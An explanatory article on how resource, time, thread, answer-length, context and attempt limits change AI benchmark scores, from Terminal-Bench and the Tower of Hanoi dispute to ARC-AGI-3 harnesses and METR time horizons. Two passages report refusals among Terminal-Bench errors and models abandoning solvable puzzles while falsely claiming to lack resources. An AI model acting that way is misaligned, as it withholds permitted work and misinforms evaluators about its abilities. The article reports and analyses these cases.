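Removing tasks changes scores even if the models stay the same. The best agent on version 3.0 solved 34.4% of tasks, according to Terminal-Bench's announcement of that version, or about 25.5 of the 74 on average. Removing two tasks that it always solved would have lowered its score to about 32.6%. Larger resource allowances raise scores, so comparing scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 cannot show how much the new limits helped.

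For this reason, Terminal-Bench now changes the first part of its version number whenever the tasks or resources change, and evaluators must then run their agents again. The second part changes when evaluators only need to regrade existing runs, for example after the maintainers correct a test. The third part changes for updates that leave old results valid, such as edits to the documentation. Readers can therefore tell from the version numbers whether two scores come from runs with the same resource settings.

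Most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals and replies that exceed a model's output-token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached that limit, and sometimes the time limit too. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. If each run included five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, that is about 65 million tokens per attempt for Sonnet 5 and 20 million for Opus 5.

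Generous time and memory limits don't help an agent whose replies are cut off. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens, which they say might have helped. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists a run with the same token count that solved 12.4% of the tasks, but no one has reported how much a higher output limit would have added.

### What a wall-clock limit measures

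A time limit seems to treat every model equally, but the time a run takes depends on more than the model. It is roughly

time = N / r + time spent running tools + time spent waiting,

where N is the number of tokens the model writes and r is the number it writes per second. Waiting includes network delays, queues at the model provider and retries after errors.

Suppose an agent has 15 minutes for a task that requires it to write 30,000 tokens and run tools for four minutes. If the provider delivers 50 tokens per second, the run takes 14 minutes and succeeds. At 40 tokens per second, it would take 16.5 minutes, so it fails at the time limit. The model and its work are the same in both cases, so a token limit would produce the same result at either speed.

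*Roboclock* (2026) measured this effect on robot tasks in which the environment keeps changing while the model generates its response. When the provider served GPT-6 Astra at 26 tokens per second instead of 18, its success rate rose from 0.8% to 3.0%. Gemini 4 Argon's success rate rose from 1.0% to 8.2% when its speed increased from 22 to 36 tokens per second. Success rates stayed at zero on tasks that needed an answer within a few seconds.

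*Roboclock* attributes Gemini's larger gain to fewer turns, with a median of three per success compared with six for Astra. Gemini's speed also rose more, by 64% compared with 44% for Astra, so the number of turns may not fully explain the difference.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) used logs from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to identify two reasons agents lost time. Delays, timeouts and retries at the model provider used up part of each agent's time. Running several tasks on one machine also slowed the software downloads that nearly every task requires, because the tasks shared the machine's network bandwidth. An evaluator who runs more tasks at once to finish sooner may therefore lower the score.

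Other evaluators have seen similar effects but could not measure them well. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for testing agents in simulated environments, notes that scores fell when model providers limited how many requests could be sent, but leaves out these results because they could not be reproduced. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the provider's servers were busier at some hours. It recommends spreading runs over different times of day and several days.

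A company testing its own model can reserve servers for the test, which outside evaluators usually cannot do. The company may therefore get a higher score than an independent laboratory with the same model and time limit.

Whether evaluators should remove these effects depends on the purpose of the score. A robot that answers too late has failed, whatever the reason for the delay. For a test of software engineering ability, a slow server is irrelevant. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses three kinds of clock to separate the causes:

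- The wall clock counts the actual time the model takes, including delays at the provider.
- The paused clock stops the simulated world while the model is thinking, so thinking costs no time.
- The token clock moves the simulated world forward by a fixed amount for every token the model writes. If one simulated second corresponds to 200 tokens, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes five seconds on any server.

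The difference between a model's scores on the paused clock and the token clock shows how much it loses by thinking at length. Scores on the wall clock also reflect the provider's speed. *ARE* has a mode similar to the paused clock, in which every action takes one simulated second. For models that answered quickly, such as GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, success rates in this mode were closer to those with real delays.

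When a task's environment doesn't change on its own, it is simpler to limit the model's work in tokens and use time limits only to catch failures. Each command needs its own time limit so that a hung command doesn't block the run. The limit on the whole run can then be high enough that working agents rarely reach it, as in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Inspect's option to count only working time also helps.

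Evaluators can use one set of runs to calculate scores at lower time limits, as they can with token limits. *AlphaDiana* (2026) did this at 17 lower time limits for three models on four reasoning benchmarks. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, at least one lower limit kept 99% or more of the original accuracy.

This suggests that the original limit was rarely binding in those tests. A much lower limit might still have reduced accuracy, since the lower limit that preserved it may have been only slightly below the original.

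### How the number of threads changes a speedup

Some benchmarks score a model by how much it speeds up a program, measured as the old running time divided by the new one. On a modern processor, much of the possible speedup comes from dividing the work between threads that run at the same time, so the score depends on how many threads the evaluator allows.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes this dependence. Suppose a share p of a program's running time can be divided evenly between threads, while the rest has to run in sequence. With n threads, the speedup is

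speedup(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

As n grows, p/n approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − p). A program that is 90% parallel can run at most ten times as fast as it does on one thread.

Suppose two models each rewrite the same program. On one thread, the first model's version, A, is 1.5 times as fast as the second model's version, B, but only 90% of A can run in parallel, compared with 99% of B. The table shows the speed of each version relative to B's speed on one thread.

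| Threads | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 11.7 | 24.4 |
| No limit | 15 | 100 |

The first model's program is faster with up to six threads and the second model's is faster with seven or more, so the evaluator's choice of machine decides which model appears to be the better programmer. The first model gets the better score on a machine with four threads, but the second model's program is about twice as fast with 32.

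In 1988, John Gustafson objected that people don't usually buy a larger machine to solve the same problem faster. They use it to solve a larger problem. Often the parallel part of the work grows with the problem while the sequential part stays about the same. If s is the share of the running time that the sequential part takes on n threads, the speedup over one thread is

speedup(n) = s + (1 − s) · n.

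Suppose the evaluator gives both programs 32 threads and an input with 32 times as much parallel work. Each thread then has as much parallel work as the original program had in total, and the sequential part takes as long as before. Program A now runs about 29 times as fast as it would on one thread, and program B about 32 times as fast. But A still takes only two thirds as long as B.

The winner therefore changes again, even though the two programs and the number of threads stay the same. A benchmark that scores speedup needs to fix both the input size and the number of threads, and both should resemble the intended use.

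### Programs that slow down with more threads

Both formulas leave out the time it takes to start and coordinate threads. Threads may also have to wait for each other or for access to memory. Because of these delays, a program can become slower as the number of threads rises.

In *HPC-Bench*, Cui, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder to rewrite the most time-consuming part of each of 92 scientific and general-purpose programs so that it could use several threads. Each model wrote ten versions without being able to run them. The researchers then timed the versions with 1, 2, 8, 16 and 32 threads.

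The best number of threads depended on the measure, even for the same programs. Both measures were based on drawing three of the ten versions. The average speedup of the best of the three was highest at around eight threads and fell beyond 16. The probability that at least one of the three was correct and at least 5% faster than the original peaked at only two threads.

With 16 threads, the best of Claude's ten versions had a mean speedup of 2.43 but a median of 0.05, or a twentieth of the original speed. Many of the original program parts finish so quickly that starting threads takes longer than the calculation, including one that takes 3.8 microseconds. The mean is much higher than the median because a few large speedups raise it. For example, the best version of a matrix multiplication program ran 49.6 times as fast as the original.

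That speedup is larger than the number of threads, so parallel work cannot be the only cause. In the single-threaded test, Claude had already made this program 4.3 times as fast, mainly by reordering the calculation to make better use of the processor's cache. A score at 16 threads combines the gains from parallel work with gains like these, and running the same versions on one thread would help separate them.

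Cui and colleagues time only the part of the program that the model rewrites. Speedups for the whole program were generally smaller, as Amdahl's law would suggest. If the rewritten part takes half of the running time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole program becomes only 1.8 times as fast.

Larger programs can benefit from more threads. In *RepoOMP*, Qian, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gathers information about a large body of code and uses a language model to make the slow parts run in parallel. They tested its output with 16, 32 and 64 threads on a machine with 64 physical processor cores. The table compares three of their results using Gemini 3 Pro with the 64-thread speedups that Amdahl's law would predict from the speedups at 16 threads.

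| Workload | Speedup with 16 threads | Predicted with 64 threads | Measured with 64 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG (numerical benchmark) | 11.9 | 26 | 9.0 |
| LINCS (molecular simulation) | 7.7 | 12 | 14.1 |
| ResNet (image recognition) | 9.4 | 16 | 13.3 |

MG has the largest speedup of the three at 16 threads and LINCS the smallest, but the order is reversed at 64 threads. MG's speedup reached about 13.2, probably at 32 threads, before falling. Qian and colleagues attribute such losses to limited memory bandwidth, threads waiting for each other and tasks too small to divide further. The predictions are rough because they attribute the whole speedup to parallel work, but they show that a measurement at one number of threads is a poor guide to results at another.

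More threads can also expose errors. A rewritten part of the video program FFmpeg passed all five of its checks with 1, 16 and 32 threads, but only four with 64. Parallel programs can contain faults that appear only when threads run in a particular order. An evaluator who checks correctness with a few threads and measures speed with many could give credit to a program that is sometimes wrong.

An evaluator also has to make sure that a program uses the threads it has. Rascoussier (2026), in *Thread Scaling of Hexaly on the TDVRPTW across Two Model Encodings*, reports a case from outside AI. A comparison of programs that plan delivery routes had given each one processor core and one hour. Hexaly's makers objected that their product was designed for several threads, so Rascoussier tested it with up to 16.

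An early version of the study concluded that one formulation of the routing problem did not benefit from giving Hexaly more threads. This was because the Python interface kept only one thread busy, however many Rascoussier requested. With the C++ interface, Hexaly used all of its threads, and its solutions to nine of the ten test problems improved. But its solution to the hardest problem got so much worse that the average barely changed. With another formulation, average quality improved steadily up to 16 threads.

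Dividing a program's processor time by its wall-clock time gives the average number of processors it kept busy. Evaluators can use this ratio to check code written by AI models. If a program has 16 threads available but keeps only one processor busy, the cause may be the model's code or the way the benchmark runs it. Only a problem in the code should lower the model's score.

No single number of threads is right for every benchmark. SPEC CPU, a long-established set of processor tests, does not prescribe a number, but testers must document the one they used (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *SPEC CPU*). In a benchmark of AI models, timing every program with one thread, with the intended machine's thread count and with a few counts in between uses no extra tokens, because the model has already written the code.

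### A fixed machine and a fixed working time

*Accelerate Bench* (2026) has agents make whole applications faster and gives each task four or eight processor cores, 4 to 32 GiB of memory and eight hours. During the run, the agent can build versions of the program and try them on a public test. Afterwards, a separate program rebuilds the final version and times it, so the agent's working time does not count towards the speedup.

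Even the choice between four and eight cores can matter. In the example of the two rewritten programs, A would win with four threads and B with eight, so a model's average score could depend partly on how many tasks use each size of machine.

*Accelerate Bench* still counts an agent's final submission if the agent uses too much memory and the system stops its program. It excludes a run if the model provider fails or the evaluators' own infrastructure cancels the run, because the agent did not cause those failures.

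This is fairer than treating every interruption alike, but excluding interrupted runs can favour short runs. Suppose each call to the provider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the run. A run with 100 calls would be interrupted about 1% of the time, and a run with 2,000 calls about 18%. If long runs are mostly attempts at difficult tasks, excluding the interrupted ones raises the score. Repeating interrupted runs at least keeps every task in the results.

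*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that relaxing Terminal-Bench 2.0's time and memory limits together raised the score by 5 to 10 percentage points. This is consistent with Anthropic's 6-point gain from removing its resource limits. Because both limits were relaxed at once, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from extra time. The paper treats the relaxed score as an upper bound on the model's performance, although a better scaffold might still raise that score.

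The benchmark's May 2026 revision is harder to interpret because the higher scores that followed reflect two kinds of repair. In a comparison by Terminal-Bench (2026), most agents scored higher on version 2.1 than on 2.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most. The new version fixed tasks that had been too sensitive to hardware and container settings, but it also repaired tasks that had stopped working properly because outside software had changed.

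A month later, the same project introduced a format with no time or resource limits. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes these challenges as requiring an agent to build an entire program that would have taken a team of experts months. An attempt lasts days and costs more than $1,000, so few evaluators will be able to repeat it often.

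## Setting limits on answer length, context and attempts

Evaluators decide how long one answer may be, how much of the earlier conversation the model can see, and how many answers it may submit. These limits apply within a run, and they can stop a model too early even when the benchmark allows plenty of time, memory and total tokens.

### Answer length and the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the reasoning of leading models collapses on hard puzzles. Critics replied that the models had reached the limit on answer length. Those models are now outdated, but the dispute shows how to separate the effect of a length limit from other causes of failure.

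*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on four puzzles that researchers can make harder step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver has to move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models had no tools and had to write out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens.

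Accuracy declined as the number of discs rose, and then dropped to nearly zero. Around the same point, the models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had reached a fundamental limit in their reasoning.

The objection starts from the length of a correct answer. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, counted about 10 tokens per move, so

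answer length ≈ 10 · (2ⁿ − 1) tokens.

Solving the puzzle with 12 discs takes 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, and solving it with 13 takes 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens. An answer limited to 64,000 tokens can therefore hold the solution for 12 discs but not for 13, however good the model is at the puzzle.

The ceiling also depends on the format. The prompt asked models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, so a model that obeyed would write the list at least twice. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a study of how models learn to solve longer problems, used a more detailed format that takes over 42,000 tokens for 9 discs and 385,000 for 12. Lawsen assumed in the first draft that models repeat the whole list after every move, but commenters pointed out that they don't.

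| What the model writes | Approximate length | Most discs that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The list of moves once | 10 tokens per move | 12 |
| The list twice, in the reasoning and in the answer | 20 tokens per move | 11 |
| The more detailed format | 80 to 95 tokens per move | 9 |
| The list so far, repeated after every move | 5 tokens times the square of the number of moves | 6 |

Raising the limit doesn't raise this ceiling much. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5 Pro and other models on the Tower of Hanoi and eight other puzzles. GPT-5 Pro has a context window of 400,000 tokens. Even if a single answer could fill that window, the ceiling at 10 tokens per move would rise only from 12 discs to 15.

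Lawsen's second objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. The Apple team included such cases and scored them as failures.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. Nearly all succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, while the full list of moves would take about 330,000. There were few trials, and writing the program tests a different ability from listing the moves, because a model can have memorized a famous program and still make a mistake somewhere in 32,767 moves.

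Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later post in which Lawsen says the comment was meant as obvious satire. Even so, its points about answer length and unsolvable puzzles are correct.

### What the length limit explains

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop the puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because the models had begun to fail at 7 or 8 discs. An 8-disc puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the token budget. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 with 8 discs, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with 10 discs. In River Crossing, most models already failed at three pairs, which take 11 moves.

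Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models stopped because they expected to run out of room. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with six models on 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 discs, all of which fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models sorted the failures into attempts that the tested model abandoned, claiming to lack the resources, and genuine attempts that went wrong.

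| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two models that gave up most often are the two that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple studied most closely, so giving up may account for many of the original failures. It can't explain an error at move 40, though, since a model that stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues also analysed only answers in the requested format, which may have excluded some of the abandoned attempts.

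In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the length limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and giving it the resulting position before each new request. With ten attempts at each size, the model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 8 discs or more. Two copies of the model working together had trouble from 4 discs and often moved back and forth without making progress. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four but struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat for three, so solution length is a poor measure of difficulty.

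A model can also fail at 8 discs with no length limit and no collapse of reasoning. If it gets each move right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 6 discs in 53% of attempts, 7 discs in 28%, 8 discs in 8% and 9 discs in fewer than 1%. Accuracy drops quickly at a constant error rate per move because each disc doubles the number of moves. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't help, because the model still has to get all of them right.

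Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple calculation fits real results badly, and argue that errors within a run are related. In their account, small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

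accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²)),

where c is the length of the task. If a model solves 8 discs half the time, this gives about 94% for 7 discs, 16% for 9 and 4% for 10. Again there is a steep drop without any change in how the model works. Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with about 200,000 answers to eight kinds of repetitive task. It fitted well in most cases, deviated systematically in some and failed completely in one.

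The limit of 64,000 tokens therefore guarantees failure from 13 discs up, and may have caused some failures at 12, where a model that wrote the list twice would have run out of tokens. The failures at 8 discs have other causes, most likely a mix of accumulated errors and stopping before the list was complete. These thresholds don't carry over to current models because they all come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

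An evaluator can avoid such a dispute by writing out the longest correct answer in the required format, counting its tokens and setting a limit that also leaves room for reasoning. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most 8 discs and allowed 30,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the list of moves alone. The evaluator should also check that every puzzle has a solution and record separately which answers were cut off, abandoned or wrong. The cut-off replies on Terminal-Bench 4.0 showed that agent benchmarks need the same record.

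### What the model can still see

When a run exceeds the context window, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages (rolling truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction).

If each turn of a game adds 5,000 tokens and the model's context window holds 175,000, the window is full after 35 turns. With rolling truncation, the scaffold then removes the oldest turn each time a new one is added, so at turn 100 the model sees only turns 66 to 100. If the model discovered in turn 10 that a red switch opens a door, that information is gone unless the model repeated it in a turn that is still visible. With compaction, the scaffold prompts the model for a summary at turn 35 and replaces the old turns with it, so the discovery is kept if the summary mentions it.

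Compaction also lets a model take more turns within a limit on total tokens. Under truncation, once the window is full, the model rereads about 175,000 tokens every turn. Under compaction, if the summary takes 5,000 tokens, the conversation grows from 5,000 to 175,000 tokens and is then summarized again, so the model rereads about 90,000 per turn on average. The same token budget then allows nearly twice as many turns. However, a summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

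Some scaffolds also discard a model's private reasoning after each action, so the model can see what it did but not why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness did this on the benchmark, a set of games with unexplained rules, and also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one sixth as many tokens.

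OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score. It also reports the two changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own context management. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

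When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the gap between the two was very large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games, together with the cost of each test (here to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
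| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The difference is 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort and 45 points when both run at high effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, and it used 49% fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved.

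The 62.7% score measures how well Astra plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down, under the same conditions as every other model. The 99.9% score measures how well it plays with the memory OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. The higher score is weak evidence of how Astra compares with another company's model, unless that model also has its own developer's context management. The higher score is also so close to the maximum that a better model could hardly exceed it.

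Mixing the two harnesses makes progress look larger than it was. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's figure of 38.3% for Sol suggests that the baseline would also have been much higher with better context management, although that figure comes from the public games, not the semi-private ones. ARC Prize labels the harness on its leaderboard, so readers can compare scores from the same harness.

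OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations that use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize defends the shared interface as a way to compare models equally, and expects a future general intelligence to be able to solve the games under those conditions. An evaluator can partly satisfy both by giving all models the same form of compaction, as McFadyen and colleagues did with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hidden reasoning is harder to treat equally, because only the developer's own interface can carry it between requests.

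### How much repeated submissions add

McFadyen and colleagues let a model keep submitting answers within a run and counted the run as successful if any of them was right. The table shows how many percentage points the later answers added to the first answer's success rate, with and without feedback on whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Added without feedback | Added with feedback | Answers needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
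|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark. Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it mostly reduced the number of answers the models needed to succeed.

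The HealthBench gain looks surprisingly large next to the 0.3 points that a larger token budget added on the same benchmark. For this analysis, McFadyen and colleagues converted the benchmark's continuous scores into passes and failures with a threshold of 0.38, so a small improvement that crosses the threshold counts as a full success. The extra answers probably also use few enough tokens to fit within the usual budget.

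Based on the last column, a limit of four answers would keep most of the gain from extra answers on three of the benchmarks but remove a good part of it on Humanity's Last Exam. These figures are averages over six models. On Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, newer models tended to gain less from extra answers because their first answer was more often right.

The gains without feedback include correct answers that the model later replaced. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting only the last answer did not lower the success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had it, but counting only the first would still remove the whole gain. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

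Feedback is realistic when users can check the work independently, by running code, verifying a formal proof or reading a tool's output. Open-ended expert questions rarely allow this, so the 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam show what the models can find when they get feedback from someone who knows the answer. Even on SWE-Bench Pro, the feedback was generous because it came from the same tests that decide the score, and these may catch faults that a programmer's own tests miss.

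Feedback also rewards guessing. On a question with five options, a model that is told whether each guess is wrong can always find the answer by the fifth guess. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. Other benchmarks also need to remove questions with few possible answers, or allow only one submission.

### One long run or ten short ones

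An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them all in one run or divide them among several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs that were each a tenth as long. They scored the ten runs by pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one run succeeds.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
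| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | From about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | From about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | From 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | From 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | From 23 to 30 million |

Splitting tokens across shorter runs starts to help once each run is long enough to finish the work. That takes about 22,000 tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam and between 2.3 and 3 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The 2.8-point gain on FrontierMath equals only about a third of one problem, because the test used 12 problems.

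Two invented tasks show why the benchmarks differ. Suppose a model always needs 3 million tokens to solve the first. It will succeed in one run of 10 million tokens but fail in all ten runs of 1 million. The second is a question the model can answer in 20,000 tokens, but it gets the answer right in only 20% of independent attempts. Ten such attempts have about an 89% chance of including a right answer. One long run helps less if the model sticks to its first idea. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer.

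Newer models gained less from splitting one long run into ten short ones on all five benchmarks, though with six models per benchmark the trend is only suggestive. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on FrontierMath, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models often get more out of a single long run, so they lose more when it is cut to a tenth. They also solve more tasks in one run, which leaves fewer for the other nine to add.

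Pass@10 is only useful to someone who can recognise the right answer among the ten. A programmer with a reliable test can run all ten attempts and keep one that passes. A person who asks a question from Humanity's Last Exam gets up to ten different answers and has no reliable way to choose between them. They could take the most common one, but this fails when the model repeats the same mistake.

The rules on attempts can matter more than the choice of model. In runs with feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, the first answer was right about 24% of the time, and 49.5% of the runs succeeded once further answers were counted. Pass@10 was 60.6%. The 24% figure is the relevant one for someone who needs one answer and can't check it.

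More attempts also give a faulty checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 100 wrong answers about 63% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where a language model marks the answers, McFadyen and colleagues found that unreliable marking did not explain the large gains from ten runs.

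## Making the tasks long enough

Even with ample tokens, memory, time and attempts, a model can show only the ability that the tasks require. If the longest task in a benchmark takes a person 12 hours, a model that could do 12 hours of work and one that could do 100 may get the same score. This is a particular problem for time horizons, which express a model's ability as a length of task. Evaluators get a time horizon by fitting a curve that continues past the longest task, so tasks of up to 12 hours can produce a time horizon of 14 hours.

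### How evaluators fit a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. If people have completed the task, it uses the geometric mean of their times. It then runs the model on each task six times. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling choices is equivalent to

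p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

h₈₀ = h · (1/4)^(1/β).

A model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours has an 80% time horizon of 3 hours if the slope is 1, and about 1.2 hours if the slope is 0.6.

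METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit on many random samples of its tasks and runs.

The curve has one slope for tasks of every length, so results on very short tasks affect the estimate for very long ones. With a 50% time horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.9, the curve predicts that the model fails about 1% of its attempts at five-minute tasks. If the model actually fails 5% of them, the slope must be about 0.6 to match. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, so for a model that still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

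In a demonstration, METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours.

### When a model fails almost nothing

If a model solves every task, the fit keeps improving as the time horizon h increases, so there is no best value. The data are compatible with a horizon of 100 hours or 100 years. If the model fails a few short tasks but solves all the longest ones, its success rate doesn't fall with task length, and the best-fitting curve is flat or rises.

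If a model fails only a few of the longest tasks, its time horizon can be calculated but depends heavily on those failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR tried several reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. METR also found a mistake in its fitting, a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

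A benchmark also needs enough long tasks, because a perfect score on only a few is weak evidence of a high success rate. Suppose a model would succeed on 50% of all possible tasks of a certain length. Its chance of solving all five tasks of that length in a benchmark is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so solving all five is fairly strong evidence that a model does better than 50%. But a model that would succeed on 80% of such tasks has a 33% chance of solving all five. For similarly strong evidence that a model does better than 80%, it would have to solve 14 out of 14 tasks, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%. Repeating the same five tasks doesn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark.

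### The top of METR's task set

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval extends well below 16 hours, so 16 hours is not a firm minimum. METR described the estimate as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

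An interval this wide leaves many practical questions open. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast in January that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Two months later, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, took the result as a sign that her forecast was too conservative, but the interval contains her whole 15-to-40-hour range. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also overlap almost completely. Since both models attempted the same tasks, comparing their results on each task might separate them better.

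A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. When METR excluded the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR traced the difference almost entirely to RE-Bench, a group of five research engineering tasks that reward optimisation. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed 25% of its attempts on average, while Opus 4.6 passed about 97%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

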